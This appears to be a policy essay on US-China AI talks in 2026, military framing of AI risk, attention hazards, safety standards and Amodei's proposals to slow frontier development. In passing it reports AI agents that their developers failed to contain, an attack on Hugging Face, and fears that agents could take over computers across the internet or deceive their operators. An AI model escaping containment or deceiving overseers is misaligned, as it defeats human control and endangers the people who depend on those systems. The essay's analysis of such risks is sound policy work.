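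But Trump and Xi had agreed in May to talk about AI, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the incidents cannot explain that decision. They may well explain why the September agreement included a channel for reporting incidents, although Chinese and American experts had wanted one for some time. In early September, Xiao cited the growing number of incidents as a reason for talks, so at least some people close to the Chinese debate made the connection.

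American officials have sometimes treated AI-based attacks as a reason to beat China rather than as a problem with the technology. Bessent said in November that any AI-based attack came from "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay ahead. But the best-documented attacks of the summer had come from American models that their developers failed to contain.

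The leaders' wider interest in stable relations fits the dates better. They had a trade truce to protect, which they extended in September until January 10, 2027, and they had agreed on lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods. AI joined a list of subjects that included farm exports, rare earths and Iran. The first session of the AI dialogue took place within the trade negotiations, whereas national security officials had led the American side in 2024. This suggests that by 2026 the talks had become part of a larger effort to keep relations stable, as China had wanted from the beginning.

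The two governments may want stability for different reasons. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's emphasis on stability as a way to prolong the truce, head off new tariffs and export controls, and buy time. Trump, who called Xi his friend while in Shenzhen, values their personal relationship and could use a deal that helps farmers after his party's losses in the midterm elections (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If this explanation is right, the AI talks depend on the truce, and a crisis over Taiwan or new tariffs could end them even if fear of AI had grown.

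Stable relations explain why the leaders talked, but they could have chosen an easier subject than AI. The technology framing probably had some influence on that choice, because it let them discuss a danger that neither had to blame on the other. Bessent's stated aim in May, keeping powerful models from non-state groups, also meets McDonnell's condition for cooperation between rivals.

Trump's tone also changed. In September he refused to slow AI development, but by November 20 he was promising guardrails. In between, voters of both parties had shown that they opposed unlimited growth in data centers, and he had replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technology failures in the United States. Fear of what AI could do at home may have influenced him more than anything Xi said, but he has not said so, and his remarks often change from one day to the next.

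Rivalry seems to have limited what these talks could cover, though it did not prevent any of them. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the May summit that strategic competition was unchanged, and events that autumn support that view. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to chips. Bessent said the race and the promise on military decisions were "two very different" matters. A government that saw AI mainly as a danger to everyone would have been willing to trade some of its lead for limits on what China builds. Washington has not publicly offered such a trade, nor has Beijing publicly offered to limit its own laboratories in return.

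## Should people who want restraint speak of a military threat?

People who want the United States and China to accept limits on AI can present it as a weapon, hoping that officials will handle it as carefully as other weapons. But officials who hear about a powerful new weapon may want to have it first, which is a reason to avoid military language.

### What security agencies can do

Security agencies can often act where a civilian regulator cannot. When the US Commerce Department used export control law against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic shut off both models within hours. No American agency responsible for AI safety had the legal power to order a shutdown. Commerce officials needed no new law and gave no public explanation.

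Secrecy can also help with safety. Only people who know how nuclear weapons work can tell whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build one, and the law forbids them to share what they know, so a consumer protection agency could not test for this. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge.

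Military language also appeals to both parties. In a Wall Street Journal article he co-wrote, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), said that legislators in both parties recognized that the United States must lead in AI to preserve national security. But leading is not what advocates of restraint want, so an advocate who gets a hearing this way still has to persuade the same legislators to accept a slower pace. In polls, most voters preferred strict rules even if those rules somewhat reduced the American lead, which suggests that the public may not need the military argument.

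Governments may also recognize AI's military value whatever advocates say, as China did in its 2017 plan. If advocates of restraint refuse to discuss military AI, generals will hear about it mainly from companies that sell it. This is a good reason to discuss weapons that armies are already buying, but a weaker reason to tell a government that superintelligence would decide every future war, since the government may not believe that yet.

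### Attention hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the danger of giving governments such ideas in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an attention hazard as a case in which drawing attention to an idea increases risk even though the idea is already known. A hostile group has many possible ways to do harm and cannot investigate them all. If its enemies keep expressing worry about one of them, the group learns which one to investigate first.

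Al-Qaeda seems to have learned about chemical and biological weapons from its enemies. In a 1999 memo that the journalist Alan Cullison later found on a computer from Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

The American and Chinese governments already pay attention to AI in general. The remaining hazard is particular claims about it, above all that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. Governments that believe this may place a higher value on winning, which in the earlier payoff example could turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

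Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as the technology that settles national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He was speaking to a state newspaper, not making policy, but governments protect and pay for strategic infrastructure, and they rarely let foreigners inspect it.

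### When the military borrows the word "safety"

Talk of a military threat can also lower the safety standards that AI has to meet. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make this case in detail in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies.

They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed methods for judging the risks of nuclear power. Starr thought that experts should estimate how dangerous a technology is, while a democratic society should decide how much danger to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Once society has set a limit, engineers can work out how often a safety system may fail. There are four standard classes of system, and the strictest allows at most one failure in 10,000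 uses, while the loosest allows one in ten.

Engineers then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies use the term without following the method. Some propose safety cases to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or saying how unlikely it must be. An officer who reads such a document may think the model has passed the same kind of assessment as other military equipment. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and would not accept a high score on a general test as proof that it can fly.

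Khlaaf and Myers West believe the idea of an arms race makes this acceptable because delay looks more dangerous than failure. They point to Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to develop a way to evaluate models like ChatGPT for military use. It ended with a new office for rapid experimentation, which has published few details of its testing methods.

Khlaaf and Myers West have better evidence that companies changed the meaning of "safety" than that race talk caused the change, since companies also had commercial reasons to prefer looser tests. They also dismiss existential risk as speculative, so their criticism applies to many advocates of restraint as well as to the companies. Those advocates could answer that a safety case written for one use will not reveal whether a model would deceive its operators, and that an army should require tests for both safety in that use and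 deception. Still, Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 memo put the risks of moving slowly above those of imperfect alignment, which is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West feared.

They do not reject security arguments altogether. They warn that unreliable AI would give China weaknesses to exploit and so leave American forces worse off. An advocate could use this argument in the Pentagon without asking anyone there to care less about winning.

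Secrecy makes lower standards harder to notice. Khlaaf and Myers West observe that companies keep their models' inner workings secret and armed forces classify how they use the models. The June order against Fable was just as hard for the public to judge. Advocates who succeed in making AI a military matter may lose the right to see what is done with it afterward.

### The British institute's new name

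Britain has already tried speaking of AI security instead of AI safety. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit crimes, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse.

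Much of the institute's work went on as before. It stayed in the science and technology ministry, kept testing advanced models, and in July 2025 launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. So the new name did not prevent work on loss of control, the danger that worries many advocates of restraint most. People worried about discrimination by AI systems lost more, because discrimination did not count as a security issue.

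The change did not give the institute the powers that make security agencies attractive. It still depended on companies for voluntary access to their models. Khlaaf and Myers West mention it as another body that measures general capabilities instead of using traditional safety engineering, but it already did this under its old name.

This is only one case, and the government may have had diplomatic reasons for the change. Days earlier, Vice President Vance had told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That June, the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In that climate, the word "security" may have helped the British institute keep doing safety research.

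### Amodei's call for a slower pace

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, is the best-known attempt to combine a warning about AI with a warning about China. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the entire internet.

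Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He did not want to halt training. He thought even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated plan could provide that time without the United States losing its lead.

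Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and could allow China to "militarily dominate democracies". In his view, companies in democracies could therefore slow down only by as much as they were ahead. Amodei asked Washington to stop sales of advanced chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad.

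The leaders of several rival companies supported Amodei, but Trump objected despite Amodei's warnings about China. Beijing also objected, unpersuaded by his warnings about AI. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media called the plan an attempt at containment and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. According to Stan, China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony.

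The essay may still have had some effect. In a sequel published on November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) noted that a White House accord with AI companies had recommended steps similar to the first one he had proposed, and praised the new channel for reporting incidents to China. The accord and the channel both came within weeks of the original essay, though Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold talks months before it.

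### Can a country slow down and stay ahead?

In *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express), a columnist objects that Amodei wants the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead. These aims conflict if Chinese companies do not slow down too. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 24 months. In that time the Americans make 12 months' worth of progress, so they gain 12 months for safety work. If they slow to three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 48 months, and they again gain 12 months.

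Every month of delay therefore shortens the American lead by a month, unless China slows down too. Trump put that lead at one year or perhaps two, about as much extra time as Amodei wants. By Trump's figures, the United States could delay that long without falling behind China, but it would have no lead left at the end. To keep its lead, it would have to slow China by as much as it slowed itself, through an agreement or export controls.

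China might also slow down somewhat without either. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, said that Chinese laboratories use distillation to stay "right on our heels". If he is right, they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down, though they could do more research of their own.

The columnist doubts that chip controls will make China stop racing. The article describes a model from researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting when it sees a catastrophe as more harmful, not when it has fewer chips. The New Indian Express counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay but only one sentence on sharing information with Beijing about incidents.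 The model is a simplified game, but its result suggests that Amodei put too little effort into persuading China that AI is dangerous.

Anthropic argued in a 2026 paper on AI leadership that a large American lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Bauschard thinks such a lead could instead tempt Beijing to move preventively against Taiwan or the American AI effort. He also asks what kind of lead is meant, since one country could have the best model while the other has more robots and factories. Only a gap in a specific ability, such as breaking into military networks, would let one side coerce the other.

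How much the two aims conflict also depends on what Washington asks of China. Amodei describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The ban would not affect who leads. A full pause would keep the United States ahead of China for as long as it lasted, so China would probably want something in return. The obvious thing to offer is chips, which Amodei wants to withhold.

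Another problem is that the third level, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, would be hard to verify. Amodei compares it to the SALT agreement, but satellites could help verify that agreement by counting missile silos. The New Indian Express points out that a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

So the United States can slow down and stay ahead for a limited time, but only if it leads in abilities that matter and its leaders are willing to use up some of that lead. China also has to slow down by about as much, by choice or for lack of chips, and Beijing has to believe that Americans want the time for safety and not for conquest. That last condition may be the hardest to meet, since Amodei urged Trump in a 2025 article to establish a "historic advantage" and Trump says that whoever wins AI wins.

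Some advocates of restraint accept this combination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China by other means. Others think Amodei asks for too little. His sequel proposes requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently. Other critics, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, think he asks for too much.

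Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the person making the proposal. He does not think Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, should decide how fast everyone goes, because Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Restrictions on Chinese laboratories would also help Anthropic, which competes with their free models. Amodei can answer that his company has made some sacrifice, since it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. But he called such measures experiments, not permanent commitments, and he wants laws that would bind every leading company.

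### Four things to ask for

The label "military threat" matters less than what a speaker asks a government to do about it. The table compares four requests.

| Message | What the government would do | Can both governments accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the rival | Build faster and deny the rival chips | No |
| Secure the models | Protect laboratories from theft and keep AI systems from escaping | Yes, if each secures its own |
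| Stop the spread | Keep dangerous models from other groups or states | Yes for terrorists and criminals, no if the other country is a target |
| Agree on limits | Restrict its own AI and let others check | Yes, if the limits do not lock in one side's advantage |

Advocates often combine these messages. Chhabra's testimony joined the first and the third, because the rival was the group he wanted to keep from copying American models. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommended in August 2026 that Congress make sure companies can build data centers in America. It also wanted the government to use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying them. These recommendations are compatible, but the one on joint guidelines is easier to present to Beijing than the one on data centers.

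Speakers cannot count on keeping their American and Chinese audiences apart. China's commerce ministry answered Amodei's blog post within two days, as if it were White House policy. Advocates can test a request by asking whether they could make it in both Washington and Beijing on the same day. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, urged the two governments to share their worries about losing control of AI and to begin discussing how to moderate its speed. That request passes the test, as does one to keep AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons.

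Gentler wording does not always help. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but thinks an "aggressively adversarial framing" makes good outcomes less likely. He may be right about the tone, but one of Beijing's main complaints about Amodei was that he wanted cooperation and containment at once, and politer language would not have changed Amodei's position on chips.

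### Claims chosen for effect

An advocate who chooses a message because it works may end up saying things they do not believe. Someone who doubts that China is racing to superintelligence could tell a senator that it is, to get money for better security at American laboratories. The security might be worth having, but the senator would keep the false belief and might later vote for a crash program because of it. If officials found out that the advocate had misled them, they would also be less likely to believe the next warning, even if it were true.

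It is more honest to choose among true claims. A researcher who worries about both unemployment and biological weapons can reasonably talk to a general about the weapons. But a speaker can still mislead by saying that AI could win wars and leaving out that its makers might lose control of it.

Bauschard similarly accuses Amodei of warning that AI could escape human control but treating it as an obedient tool when he discusses China. That is not quite fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes also mentions the risk that Chinese projects will lose control. But it says American companies are "carefully preventing" this risk, which is hard to reconcile with an essay prompted partly by an American company's failure to contain its agents. Amodei probably believes what he says about China, since he was already saying it in January 2025, long before he wanted to slow down.

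Honesty can also conflict with Bostrom's concern about attention. Someone who believes superintelligence would decide wars might keep quiet to avoid tempting governments, but then voters would not hear about something that could affect their lives. Silence would also achieve little now that Trump says much the same in public. Such a person can state the belief openly, along with the dangers to the winner that Katzke and Futerman describe.
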